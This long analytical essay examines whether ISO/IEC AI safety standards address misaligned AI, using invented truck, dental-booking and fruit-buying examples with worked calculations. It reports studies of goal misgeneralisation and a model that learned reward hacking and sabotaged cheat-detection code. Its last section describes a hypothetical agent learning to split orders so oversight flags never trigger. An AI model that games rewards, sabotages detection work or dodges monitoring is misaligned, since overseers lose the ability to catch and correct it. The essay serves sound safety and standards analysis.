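Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The term is limited to what people do, so it doesn't cover a misaligned system's behaviour, even though the supplier didn't intend that either. When the pallet truck fails to give way, for example, the merchant is still using it to carry bricks, which is what it was bought for, so nobody is misusing it.

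Clauses 6.2.4 and 6.2.5 have the same limit. Under them, designers should consider the collective experience of end users and "predictable, known human behaviour". That made sense in 2014, when the products in question didn't learn behaviour of their own. Misalignment can still fall within the Guide, because the search for hazards in the third step isn't confined to human behaviour. But the Guide has no standing instruction to imagine what the truck might have learned to do, as it does for what people might do with it.

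The limit also causes trouble when an AI system uses another product. If the merchant lets a software agent dispatch the trucks, the agent might send them all through the customer entrance at noon because that route is shortest. The supplier didn't intend the trucks to be used this way, and the agent's behaviour may be quite predictable, but it falls outside the definition because it isn't human behaviour. A committee could fix this by deleting the word "human", but it would then have to decide who is responsible for predicting what somebody else's agent will do.

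### How much do failure-free tests prove?

Estimating the risk requires a probability, and an obvious way to get one is to test. Suppose the manufacturer stages *n* encounters between the truck and a person, and the truck hits nobody. If *p* is the probability of a collision in each encounter, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is the solution of:

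(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is what statisticians call the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, 3/*n* is an approximate upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence. If *p* were above that limit, *n* tests in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that *p* is below the limit.

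The table applies the rule to a truck that meets people 500 times a day, or 182,500 times a year.

| Failure-free tests | Upper limit on *p* | Collisions a year that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 18,250 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,825 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 183 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 0.18, or one in five and a half years |

A system can pass three thousand tests without a failure and still cause a collision every two days. A note in clause 7.3.1 of Guide 51 likewise states that a lack of past accidents "does not necessarily imply a low risk".

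These figures also assume that each test has the same probability of failure and is independent of the others. The truck must stay the same during and after the tests, so it can't keep learning. The testers must notice every failure. The test encounters must be a fair sample of those in the yard, and the truck must not behave differently because it is being tested.

Misalignment tends to break the assumption about sampling. If the manufacturer runs three million tests in its warehouse, where staff always step aside, the second truck will pass every one, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of one collision per million encounters. The true rate in the yard is one per thousand, so the limit is too low by a factor of 1,000. Running ten times as many tests in the warehouse would increase that factor to 10,000.

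A small number of well-chosen tests would do far better. When people don't notice the truck, 5% of encounters end in a collision, so sixty such encounters would produce at least one collision with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The manufacturer could use a dummy, and since the truck never slows down for anybody, an observer would probably see the problem on the first run. But this only works if somebody suspects that it matters whether people step aside. If the relevant difference were the colour of people's jackets, sixty tests with a motionless dummy in a staff jacket might reveal nothing.

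When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC TR 24028 suggests the "precautionary principle" of the UN Environment Programme, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle favours acting on a suspected bad goal before anyone has measured how often it leads to harm. It doesn't specify how strong the suspicion has to be, and a company could use it to justify almost any precaution or dismiss it as too vague to apply.

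### The reply from functional safety

Safety engineers have known for decades that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Their main standard for electrical and programmable equipment, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer with no other evidence would need about 34 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate level 1 and 34,000 years to demonstrate level 4.

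IEC 61508 therefore doesn't rely on it. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a mistake in the design or the specification. Engineers calculate rates for random failures, but they don't have to calculate the probability of mistakes such as a programmer misreading a requirement. They guard against systematic failures with a disciplined process of specification, review, testing and documentation that becomes stricter at higher levels. They also add safety functions that are independent of the main control system.

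A wrong learned goal looks like a systematic fault because every copy of the truck has it, it shows up whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, and only a design change will remove it. On this view, misalignment is a new case of a known problem, and functional safety already has the tools for it.

The argument for independent safety functions is strong. The merchant could fit the truck with a laser scanner that cuts the power whenever something comes within two metres. The scanner doesn't depend on the truck's goal. If it misses one person in a thousand, and the truck meets ten unaware customers a day, it will miss one every 100 days on average. Because 5% of those customers will fail to jump clear, the truck will hit someone about once every 2,000 days instead of once every two days. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, includes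 this approach in clause 10.2.3, on supervision functions that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits.

But the scanner works because someone has recognised the hazard, a simple device can measure it, and the truck has a safe state, which is standing still. (Even this needs care, since a sudden stop might tip the bricks onto somebody, and clause 6.3.2 of Guide 51 warns against measures that create a new intolerable risk.) The dental booking assistant meets at most the first of these three conditions. A device that detected the harm would have to identify which callers were in pain, which is most of the assistant's job, and switching the assistant off would leave everyone without an appointment.

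The calculation above assumes that the scanner's misses are unrelated to what the truck has learned, but continued training could also make that false. If the truck keeps learning after the merchant installs the scanner, and each emergency stop delays a delivery, its training will favour routes with fewer stops. Some of those routes may be empty of people, but others may pass shelving that hides people from the scanner. The introduction to TR 5469 warns more generally that continuously improving a model undermines efforts to demonstrate its safety, because the function moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

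A second truck controller wouldn't help much if it were a copy of the first, since both would have learned the same rule, so Clause 10.2.4 of TR 5469 covers diversity as well as redundancy. Two controllers that learned from different people in different warehouses would be less likely to share a wrong goal, though they still might if staff stepped aside in both warehouses.

The other half of the reply, rigour of process, is less convincing for learned goals, because a reviewer can't trace a requirement to lines of code in a trained model. TR 5469 recognises this difficulty and has an annex on how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. Where compliance with existing standards can't be shown directly, clause 7 offers a "three-stage realization principle", which divides an AI system into acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing inputs into outputs. Developers choose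 desirable properties for each stage and set criteria for judging whether the system has them.

Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a set of slides on the JTC 1 website, lists properties that include specifiability, verifiability, robustness and "domain shift", which concerns differences between training conditions and conditions of use. Under verifiability, Mariani asks how to determine when verification is complete. That is the right question to ask about the pallet truck, and the table of failure-free tests shows why counting tests won't answer it. Domain shift is perhaps the most useful property on the list, because a team that took it seriously would compare warehouse staff with customers.

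The criteria fit some parts of the truck better than others. Mariani asks for a definition of a "correct" output and suggests measuring performance by pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. These measures suit a camera that has to find people in a picture. The second truck might score perfectly on all of them, since it detects every customer in the yard and locates them exactly. Its error is in how it acts after detecting them, and the developers would need a separate criterion for that.

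TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so none of this is compulsory. SC 42's successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers requirements, guidance and examples. As a Technical Specification, it can set requirements, but it will apply only where somebody has decided that an AI system has a safety-related function. A self-driving truck will qualify. The merchant, the dentist and the insurer may all use AI to decide who waits and who gets paid, but they are unlikely to consider those systems safety-related.

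## Can a misaligned system be robust?

The dentist and the insurer probably wouldn't pay for a functional safety assessment, but a supplier might well assure them that its AI system is robust. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The definition doesn't specify what counts as performance or how high the level has to be. A misaligned system can therefore be robust if the measure of performance ignores its aim, or even by the right measure if it performs equally badly in all circumstances.

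### What does each document mean by robustness?

The definition in ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), Part 1 of the 24029 series, is almost identical to the vocabulary's. According to a note, Part 1 mainly covers changes in a system's input data, though the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure. No system could meet the definition literally, since any system performs worse when it loses power. Testers therefore have to choose which circumstances to consider, and whether a system counts as robust can depend heavily on which ones they leave out.

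TR 24028, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), connects robustness with what people meant the system to do. Clause 9.7 relates it to proper operation "as intended by its developers", and clause 9.10.3 to the ability to keep operating "according to its design". On a strict reading of clause 9.7, the misaligned booking assistant was never robust, because nobody intended it to serve whoever asks first. But the clause's example of robustness is a model that handles unknown inputs because it hasn't overfitted, and its remedy is to train on large datasets that include noisy data. The assistant could just as easily have learned the wrong rule from a million noisy phone calls if the patients in pain had still called first.

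Clause 9.10.3 then has a separate version for each of four kinds of task. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Task | Requirement | At the dental surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation (estimating values between known ones) | Acceptable "amplitude of response" on any valid input | The estimated length of a filling doesn't jump from 20 minutes to three hours because the patient is a year older |
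| Classification | Consistent classes for known inputs and for others within a certain range | Two callers with nearly the same details both get "early" or both get "late" |
| Solving | A solution that is still effective after an acceptable change to the problem | The diary still works when one dentist is ill |
| Scoring | Consistent confidence in a ranking, for known inputs and for others within an acceptable range | A new patient gets a priority score close to those of similar patients |

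The definitions of robustness for classification and scoring mostly require similar inputs to get similar outputs. Treating patients in order of arrival easily meets that requirement. It may even do better than treating those with the greatest need first, because arrival times are less noisy than patients' descriptions of their pain. Only the definition for solving uses the word "effective", and whether a solution is effective depends on what it is for.

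ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, is more specific about performance. According to arc42, a website on software quality, it defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its "functional correctness". arc42 adds that software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed, while AI developers use it to mean how well a system does its intended tasks. So the booking assistant doesn't count as robust just because it always answers quickly. But a tester can't measure correctness without a set of right answers, which somebody has to choose.

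### How the 24029 series works

Part 1 covers statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. With a statistical method, the tester measures performance on a reference dataset and then on datasets representing changed circumstances. If performance drops only slightly, the system counts as robust. A formal method proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range. Empirical methods include field trials and benchmarks, and they rely partly on expert judgement, so another team might not get the same result. According to ISO/IEC, testers usually combine these methods because each covers only some aspects of robustness.

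They also warn that a badly chosen metric can mislead. Suppose that 95 of every 100 callers want a check-up and five are in pain. An assistant that treats everyone as a check-up patient is 95% accurate. Part 1 suggests averaging the accuracy for each class, which would give this assistant 50%, since it scores 100% on callers who want a check-up and 0% on callers in pain.

In Part 1's workflow, the team sets its robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has passed. If it hasn't, the team goes back to an earlier step, where it may add goals or modify the metrics. A careful team could use this loop to replace a metric that overlooks emergencies, but the loop also allows a team to replace a metric just because the system keeps failing it. Stakeholders can be asked to approve the criteria beforehand, which would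 help if they included the dentist.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is a full International Standard on formal methods. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and applies a method that produces a proof that the requirement holds, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. Part 2 describes four properties a tester might check.

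| Property | What the tester checks | For the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same when the inputs vary | Does a patient keep her early slot if she rings five minutes later? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the inputs change | How far does her priority move if her pain gets one point worse? |
| Relevance | How much each input matters compared with the others | Does pain count for more than the time of the request? |
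| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can get into certain states | Can the diary end up with a check-up in every early slot? |

Relevance comes closest to alignment. It could distinguish the two booking assistants before the online page opened, since one responds to pain and the other to the time of the request. Reachability could also help, if somebody thought to describe the unwanted diary. But stability is the property that ISO/IEC recommend for any decision-making process that a neural network handles. Their definition of sensitivity appears to contain a mistake. A note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which, taken literally, would make an assistant that ignores pain the more sensitive one.

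All four properties depend on the "domain", meaning the set of possible inputs. Part 2 requires clearly defined attributes for the domain and recommends training data that is representative of the inputs the network will receive in use. A late draft also included an example in which the developers had considered "all relevant features and qualities" for the network's goal, but ISO/IEC removed it before publication. Although it was only an example, it might have led a team to list the features that matter to the goal, which for the dentist would have included pain.

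ISO/IEC still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as a draft in June 2026. The draft text, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise tests robustness inside the domain, and Austrian German tests robustness outside it. A change in the mix of users can also matter, such as when a system designed for equal numbers of men and women has users who are 80% men.

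The draft's main pass rule is simple. Let *M* be the chosen performance metric and *τ* a threshold that the organisation sets before the test:

*M*(usual conditions) − *M*(changed conditions) < *τ*

The organisation has to justify the threshold in its documentation, and the metric has to suit the system's task. ISO/IEC refer to other standards for metrics suited to classification, regression and recommendation, but a metric that suits recommendation systems in general may not measure what the dentist wants from hers.

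### The local robustness condition

Formal methods often start with a single input and check its surroundings. In Part 2's example, the network has correctly labelled an image as a car, and the tester wants a proof that it will do the same for every version rotated by up to five degrees. For a classifier whose inputs are numbers, a common way to write such a condition is:

*f_c*(*x*) > *f_k*(*x*)  for every *k* ≠ *c* and every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε*

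The network computes a score *f_k* for each class *k* and picks the class with the highest score. It assigns class *c* to the starting input *x*₀. ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest change in any one component of the input, so *x* can be any point in a box around *x*₀ whose size is set by *ε*. If the condition holds, the network assigns class *c* to every input in the box.

Suppose the booking assistant uses a tiny network with two inputs. The first, *p*, is the patient's pain, from 0 to 1. The second, *q*, is how quickly she asked: it starts at 1 when booking opens and falls by 0.1 every hour. Two units compute the scores for an early and a late slot:

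*h*₁ = max(0, 2*q* + *p* − 1)  (early)

*h*₂ = max(0, *p* − 2*q* + 1)  (late)

The margin is *m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the patient gets an early slot if it is above zero.

A tester tries a patient who has pain of seven out of ten (*p* = 0.7) and calls three hours after booking opens (*q* = 0.7). Her scores are *h*₁ = 1.1 and *h*₂ = 0.3, so the margin is 0.8 and she gets an early slot.

To check a box with *ε* = 0.1, the tester replaces each input with the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 and carries the intervals through the network. The lowest possible *h*₁ is 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, and the highest possible *h*₂ is 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 0.6. The margin is at least 0.2 anywhere in the box, which proves that she keeps her early slot even if her pain changes by up to a point and her call moves by up to an hour. The table shows the same calculation for larger boxes.

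| | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.15 | *ε* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 1 |
| *h*₁ | 0.8 to 1.4 | 0.65 to 1.55 | 0.2 to 2 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1.2 |
| *m* | 0.2 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 1.55 | −1 to 2 |
| Result | Certified | Inconclusive | Failed, once the tester finds a counterexample |

With *ε* = 0.15, the intervals allow a margin below zero, but no patient in the box gets a late slot. The method is too pessimistic because it uses low pain to compute the lowest *h*₁ and high pain to compute the highest *h*₂, and one patient can't have both. A more precise method would track *p* and certify the box.

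With *ε* = 0.3, the decision can change. A patient with the same pain who rings three hours later (*q* = 0.4) has scores of 0.5 and 0.9, so she gets a late slot. This one case is enough to disprove the condition.

### A certificate for the wrong decision

The counterexample hints at what this network has learned. When both units are above zero, the pain term cancels:

*m* = (2*q* + *p* − 1) − (*p* − 2*q* + 1) = 4*q* − 2

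When only one unit is above zero, the margin still has the same sign as *q* − 0.5, so the patient's pain never affects whether she gets an early slot. She gets one if she asks within five hours of booking opening, and not otherwise.

Now the surgery opens its online page at midnight. A patient with pain of nine out of ten rings at eight in the morning, so *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2. With *ε* = 0.1, her early score lies between 0 and 0.6 and her late score between 1.2 and 1.8, so the margin is at most −0.6 across the whole box. The tester can certify that she will get a late slot even if her pain is slightly worse or she calls slightly earlier. A healthy patient who books at midnight has a margin of 1 and gets the early slot.

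A fair objection is that Part 2's example starts from a *correctly* classified image. ISO/IEC also state that a stability criterion relies on "pre-existing information of the expected output". A tester who knew that the patient in agony should come first would reject the certificate. But the tester would have found the problem by knowing the right answer, and the proof would have added nothing. If all the test cases came from the telephone era, every starting answer would be correct and the certificates would look impressive.

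One example in the draft of Part 3 uses another measure, Shannon entropy, which describes how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are. Low entropy means the model is confident, and ISO/IEC treat low entropy across all predictions as suggesting more robustness. A system that confidently pursues the wrong aim would also do well on this measure.

### Have researchers seen this happen?

The best-known demonstration of wrong learning, or "goal misgeneralisation", comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It was rewarded only for reaching the coin.

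During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, picking up the coin only by accident.

Whether this agent was robust depends on the metric. It coped well with the change when measured by the share of levels in which it reached the far end, but much worse when measured by the share of coins it collected. The researchers distinguished between a failure of capability, in which an agent stops acting sensibly in new conditions, and a failure of goal, in which it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness uses the single word "performance" for both.

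The researchers also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. This is encouraging for developers who can identify what to vary. In CoinRun, the researchers already knew what to vary because they had set up the failure deliberately.

Language models can make a similar mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's Gopher model example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown numbers and then worked out a simple sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked at least one pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. It had apparently learned to ask before answering, when the intended rule was to ask only if necessary.

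*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato et al., 2025) reports a more worrying result from Anthropic. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also started to behave badly in ways that nobody had trained. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

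The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A tester who varied only the chats, using typos, rude users or different languages, might well have found that it behaved well consistently. This is a less clear example than CoinRun because the reward was also faulty and the researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge of the cheats. But it shows that a current kind of language model can behave well across one wide range of inputs and badly in another.

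### Would a better test catch the wrong goal?

A defender of the 24029 series could reply that these systems aren't robust, and that a proper test would have shown it. The CoinRun agent collects fewer coins when the coin is moved, so its performance drops. On this view, goal misgeneralisation is just poor robustness outside the training conditions, and the standards already have a term for it.

The reply holds for wrong learning, provided the test has a suitable metric and suitable cases, but it fails for wrong specification. The table uses invented figures for three booking assistants. The metric is the share of early slots that go to the patients who most need them, and the largest allowed drop is five percentage points.

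| What the assistant does | Telephone only | After the online page opens | Drop | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the greatest need | 100% | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| Serves whoever asks first | 100% | 15% | 85 | No |
| Fills early slots by the evening before, mostly with check-ups | 20% | 20% | 0 | Yes |

The first-come, first-served assistant fails, as the defender predicted. If the tester had measured the share of early slots filled, all three assistants would have scored 100% in both periods and passed. They would also have passed if the tester had used the right metric but tested only telephone cases.

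The last assistant passes even with the right metric and the right cases. Its developers trained it on the wrong score, so it serves the dentist equally badly in all conditions and therefore maintains its level of performance. A buyer can guard against this by setting a minimum level of performance as well as a maximum drop. But the minimum is a performance requirement, and a certificate of robustness alone wouldn't show that the system met it.

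Finding the right test cases can take little effort. The draft of Part 3 describes test data made of "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. The tester could enter two patients who ask at the same time, one in agony and one with no pain. If both get the same slot, pain isn't affecting the decision. A healthy patient who matches the urgent ones in every other way, such as asking early and living nearby, would expose any rule that relies on just one of those other features. A patient in pain who has none of those other features would expose a rule that requires both pain and an early call.

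Whether the assistant passes still depends on the exact pass rule. In one of the draft's examples, a tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a sentiment classifier becomes more confident that the text is positive, or that its confidence "at least does not decrease more than a certain threshold". The equivalent test for the dentist would be to raise a patient's pain and check that her priority goes up. For a patient who rings at eight after the online page has opened, raising *p* from 0.7 to 1 in the tiny network leaves the margin at −1.2, so the assistant fails if the rule requires her priority to rise but passes if the rule only requires it not to fall.

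These tests work when people can list the features that might matter and vary them separately. That is realistic for a booking assistant with a dozen inputs. It is much harder for a language model that reads whole documents, because the model may rely on a feature that nobody has a name for, or on whether the task looks like a chat.

The draft also allows for a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing the right aim: a system can detect inputs that differ from its training data and hand control to an operator. If the surgery's assistant recorded the time of each request, a midnight booking would look very unusual, and the receptionist could take over before anyone lost an early slot. But the tiny network only receives the time since booking opened, so a midnight booking and a call at eight on the old system both arrive as *q* = 1, and the detector wouldn't flag the healthy patient. Monitoring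 the system in use would work better. ISO/IEC would require organisations to collect data regularly once a system is running and test it against the original thresholds. With the right metric, this would catch the drop from 100% to 15%, though only after some patients had waited in pain.

### How far do formal methods reach?

Part 2 describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, but acknowledges that they can have trouble with scale. A method can be applicable to a network without working well on it.

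Each unit of the kind used in the example can be either at zero or above it, and exact methods have to account for both cases. Two units allow four combinations and 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although good methods rule out most of them without checking each one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 such units, built for an aircraft collision avoidance system. These networks were good test cases because they had only five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft.

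Carrying intervals through a network is much faster, taking only a few times as long as running the network, but the intervals become too wide. In the example with *ε* = 0.1, the margin varies between 0.4 and 1.2, but the method gives 0.2 to 1.4, which is one and a half times as wide. If each of 50 layers widened the range by the same factor, the final range would be more than 600 million times too wide and would prove nothing. Developers can train a network so that its intervals stay narrow, but this usually makes the network somewhat less accurate.

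Methods based on sampling work on larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to an image many times and took the class that a network with about 25 million parameters chose most often. On 49% of images from ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, this smoothed classifier was correct and guaranteed to stay correct under small changes to the image. The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

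The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and their inputs are text, which is hard to describe as ranges of numbers. If each word in a 100-word request had five acceptable synonyms, the request would have about 10⁷⁸ versions. A tester might still prove something about a small component, such as a filter on the model's output, or use sampling to estimate how often the model's answer changes.

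Better algorithms and faster computers may well extend these limits, but testers would still need a precise statement to prove. A tester can write one for an aircraft by specifying which advice is wrong at which distance. Proving that a general assistant "does what the user meant" would require a mathematical definition of that phrase covering every request, and a developer who could write that definition would also have a much better training objective.

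## What does controllability require of an AI system?

Users who can't prove what an AI system is aiming at might settle for being able to stop it. ISO/IEC 22989, as reproduced by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, calls a system controllable if it allows "a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". The definition doesn't mention goals, and it sets no minimum for what an intervention has to achieve, so a button that only dims the screen might qualify. A misaligned system with a good stop button qualifies just as an aligned one does, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a system is aligned.

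### Two meanings of "control"

ISO/IEC 22989 defines control as "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives". Stopping a machine, steering it and changing its settings are all control in this sense.

ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word "control" differently. Clause 3.21 defines a control as a measure that modifies risk, which could be a policy, a review meeting or a training course. A company could apply all the controls in Annex A, which are of this kind, and still need a day to switch off its AI system. The two meanings can overlap, since a stop button is a way to act on a process and also reduces risk. But an auditor who confirms that the controls are in place hasn't necessarily checked that anyone can intervene.

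*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) distinguishes control of equipment, which is its subject, from the management sense of "control" in ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk (clause 5.1). It defines the verb "control" in the engineering sense, as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. On that definition, control depends on somebody having the right expectation. If the people monitoring a system expect the same wrong result that it is aiming for, they will find no difference to correct.

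### Who gets control over whose system?

TR 24028 doesn't define controllability, but clause 9.4 describes achieving it by giving an operator a reliable way to take over from the AI system. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the question to settle beforehand is "who is offered what control over whose AI systems". The candidates include the service provider, the supplier of the underlying AI, the user and a regulator.

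Suppose a fruit wholesaler uses a software agent to buy from growers' websites. Three parties can control the agent in different ways. The wholesaler's buyer can pause it, the software supplier can change its instructions, and the company that trained the underlying model can retrain or withdraw it. If the agent has learned the wrong goal, the buyer will probably notice first, but only the supplier and the model's developer can correct it.

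Clause 9.4.2 adds that decision makers should have real freedom to weigh the system's output against other considerations, and that domain experts should be able to give feedback, partly because they can spot spurious correlations. This is good advice for finding wrong goals. For example, an experienced fruit buyer knows that strawberries are often cheap because the shops already have too many.

In TS 8200, the "controller" can be an authorised human or another external agent, without specifying which. A second AI system could therefore be the controller, even if it had learned the same wrong goal as the first. Clause 5.1 treats a controllable product as two systems, one that realises the AI and one that realises controllability, and counts the second as the external agent, so a stop function can be external to the AI even when the same supplier provides both in one product.

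### States and transitions

Under clause 5.1 of TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it can accept and execute instructions that move it from one state to another.

A state is a stage of operation. The fruit agent might have four: searching for offers, paying, waiting for approval, and stopped. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people (through logs, for instance), and be reachable through defined operations. "Stopped" easily meets all four. "Buying fruit that nobody will eat" is very meaningful to the business, but people can't see it from the logs unless they compare the orders with what greengrocers want.

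The wholesaler wants the agent to buy produce that greengrocers will take before it rots. But during training, the agent earned a point for every pound it saved against the previous day's market price, and it learned to buy whatever had fallen in price.

TS 8200 has terms that describe part of this problem. It defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". This is much broader than freedom from harm in Guide 51, because a cold store full of rotting strawberries is an unwanted consequence even if it injures nobody. Clause 5.2 adds that a system can be in an unsafe state and still operate as specified. That fits the fruit agent if its specified goal is savings, and it is about as close as the clause comes to addressing a wrong specification.

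The clause doesn't specify who must find the consequences unwanted. In its example, an AI system wrongly predicts that someone won't repay a loan and blocks it. The clause counts this as a failure but not necessarily as an unsafe state, though the person who needed the loan might disagree.

Two other passages together would make it hard to call any deep-learning system safe while its goal was unknown, which few companies would accept in practice. A note to the definition of "unsafe state" includes uncertain states, and according to clause 5.3.1, a deep-learning system can always have states that nobody has identified.

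A system can change state because a controller instructs it to, a condition it monitors is met, or an outside event forces the change. If the change fails, clause 5.3.4 allows the system to return to its original state and either retry or stay there. This is sensible for a failed software update, but after a failed stop instruction it returns the system to the state the controller was trying to end.

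### A handover at the fruit wholesaler

ISO/IEC distinguishes *transferring* control from *applying* it. A transfer hands over the control points, which are the switches, functions or other parts of the interface through which someone can act on the system. Taking them over is called "engagement" and releasing them is called "disengagement". The new controller does not have to apply any control in between.

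Real agents already have such interfaces. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) cites OpenAI's Operator, which let users take control by hovering over its virtual browser. The fruit agent has a dashboard that flags any order above £1,000. The table shows one takeover, with invented figures.

| Minutes and seconds | What happens | Part of the process |
|---|---|---|
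| 0:00 | The agent orders £1,200 of strawberries and the dashboard flags the order | Observing the state |
| 0:40 | The buyer sees the flag and clicks "take over" | Starting the engagement |
| 1:00 | The agent finishes a payment, stops and confirms that she has control | Completing the transfer |
| 1:00 to 5:00 | She works out which orders have gone through | Resolving uncertainty |
| 5:00 to 10:30 | She cancels orders and caps further purchases of strawberries | Applying control |
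| 10:30 to 11:00 | She hands the controls back and the agent resumes | Disengagement |

In the first minute, the agent placed three more strawberry orders at £200 each. One was already on a lorry, so she couldn't cancel it. Under Clause 5.3.5, designers should consider irreversible side effects, and here those depend mostly on what the agent did in the minute before it stopped.

The agent normally saves the firm £6 a minute compared with buying by phone, so the ten-minute pause cost £60. The buyer's time cost about £5. Suppose that, when something really is wrong, a takeover prevents a loss of £1,300. If *p* is the probability that something is wrong, taking over is worthwhile when:

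*p* × £1,300 > £65, or *p* > 5%

If the handover took an hour because she had to ring the supplier, it would cost about £390, and she would need to be 30% sure of a real problem before intervening. So a slow or expensive handover makes people intervene later and less often, even though the mechanism works. False alarms have a similar effect. If only one flag in fifty indicates a real problem, she loses money on average by responding to flags without other evidence.

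The introduction to TS 8200 recognises that uncertainty affects both sides of a transfer of control. The buyer doesn't know at first which payments are pending. By the time the agent resumes, prices have changed, and it may treat the cancelled strawberries as an order it still has to place.

The drafters seem to have lowered their ambitions. ISO/IEC's original proposal for the document said that a transfer of control "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The published introduction keeps those limits but says only that transfers "ideally" meet them. The proposal also spoke of using control to make systems "behave as intended and within functional safety limits", but the matching sentence in the published text omits those words.

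Road-vehicle engineers have a way to grade control instead of treating it as present or absent. ISO 26262, their functional safety standard, rates hazards partly by how controllable they are, from C0 to C3, where C3 is the worst. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes this formula for highly automated vehicles:

*C* = min(3, *T* + Δ)

*T* grades how well the vehicle can transfer control, from 0 to 3, and Δ is a penalty for poor predictability. A vehicle with *T* = 1 and a one-point penalty would get *C* = 2. Under this rule, a smooth handover can partly make up for unpredictable behaviour but can't erase the penalty. A similar grade for the fruit agent would be more informative than saying that it has a stop button.

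### What does a tested stop button leave out?

Clause 9 of TS 8200 covers verifying and validating controllability, including functional tests, and the annexes give examples of how to document the results. If the supplier presses "take over" 500 times and the agent stops within 20 seconds every time, that is useful evidence that the button works. By the rule of three, the chance that the agent fails to stop in that time is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

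But with each takeover during training, the agent lost ten minutes of bargains, or about 60 points. Large orders triggered flags, which led to takeovers. An agent that happened to split a £1,200 order into two of £600 kept buying, so training favoured splitting. The agent can learn this without any concept of being switched off. It never disobeys an instruction, but the buyer has fewer occasions to give one.

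This agent is still controllable under ISO/IEC 22989, because she can intervene at any time. It also accepts and executes instructions, as TS 8200 requires. Whether it represents its states well enough is debatable, since the log records every order but the pattern that matters no longer triggers a flag. The agent isn't in an "out of control state" either, because TS 8200 reserves that term for a system that "cannot listen for or execute" feasible instructions. The definition's note lists causes such as lost communication and "system defection", which presumably means a defect, not disloyalty.

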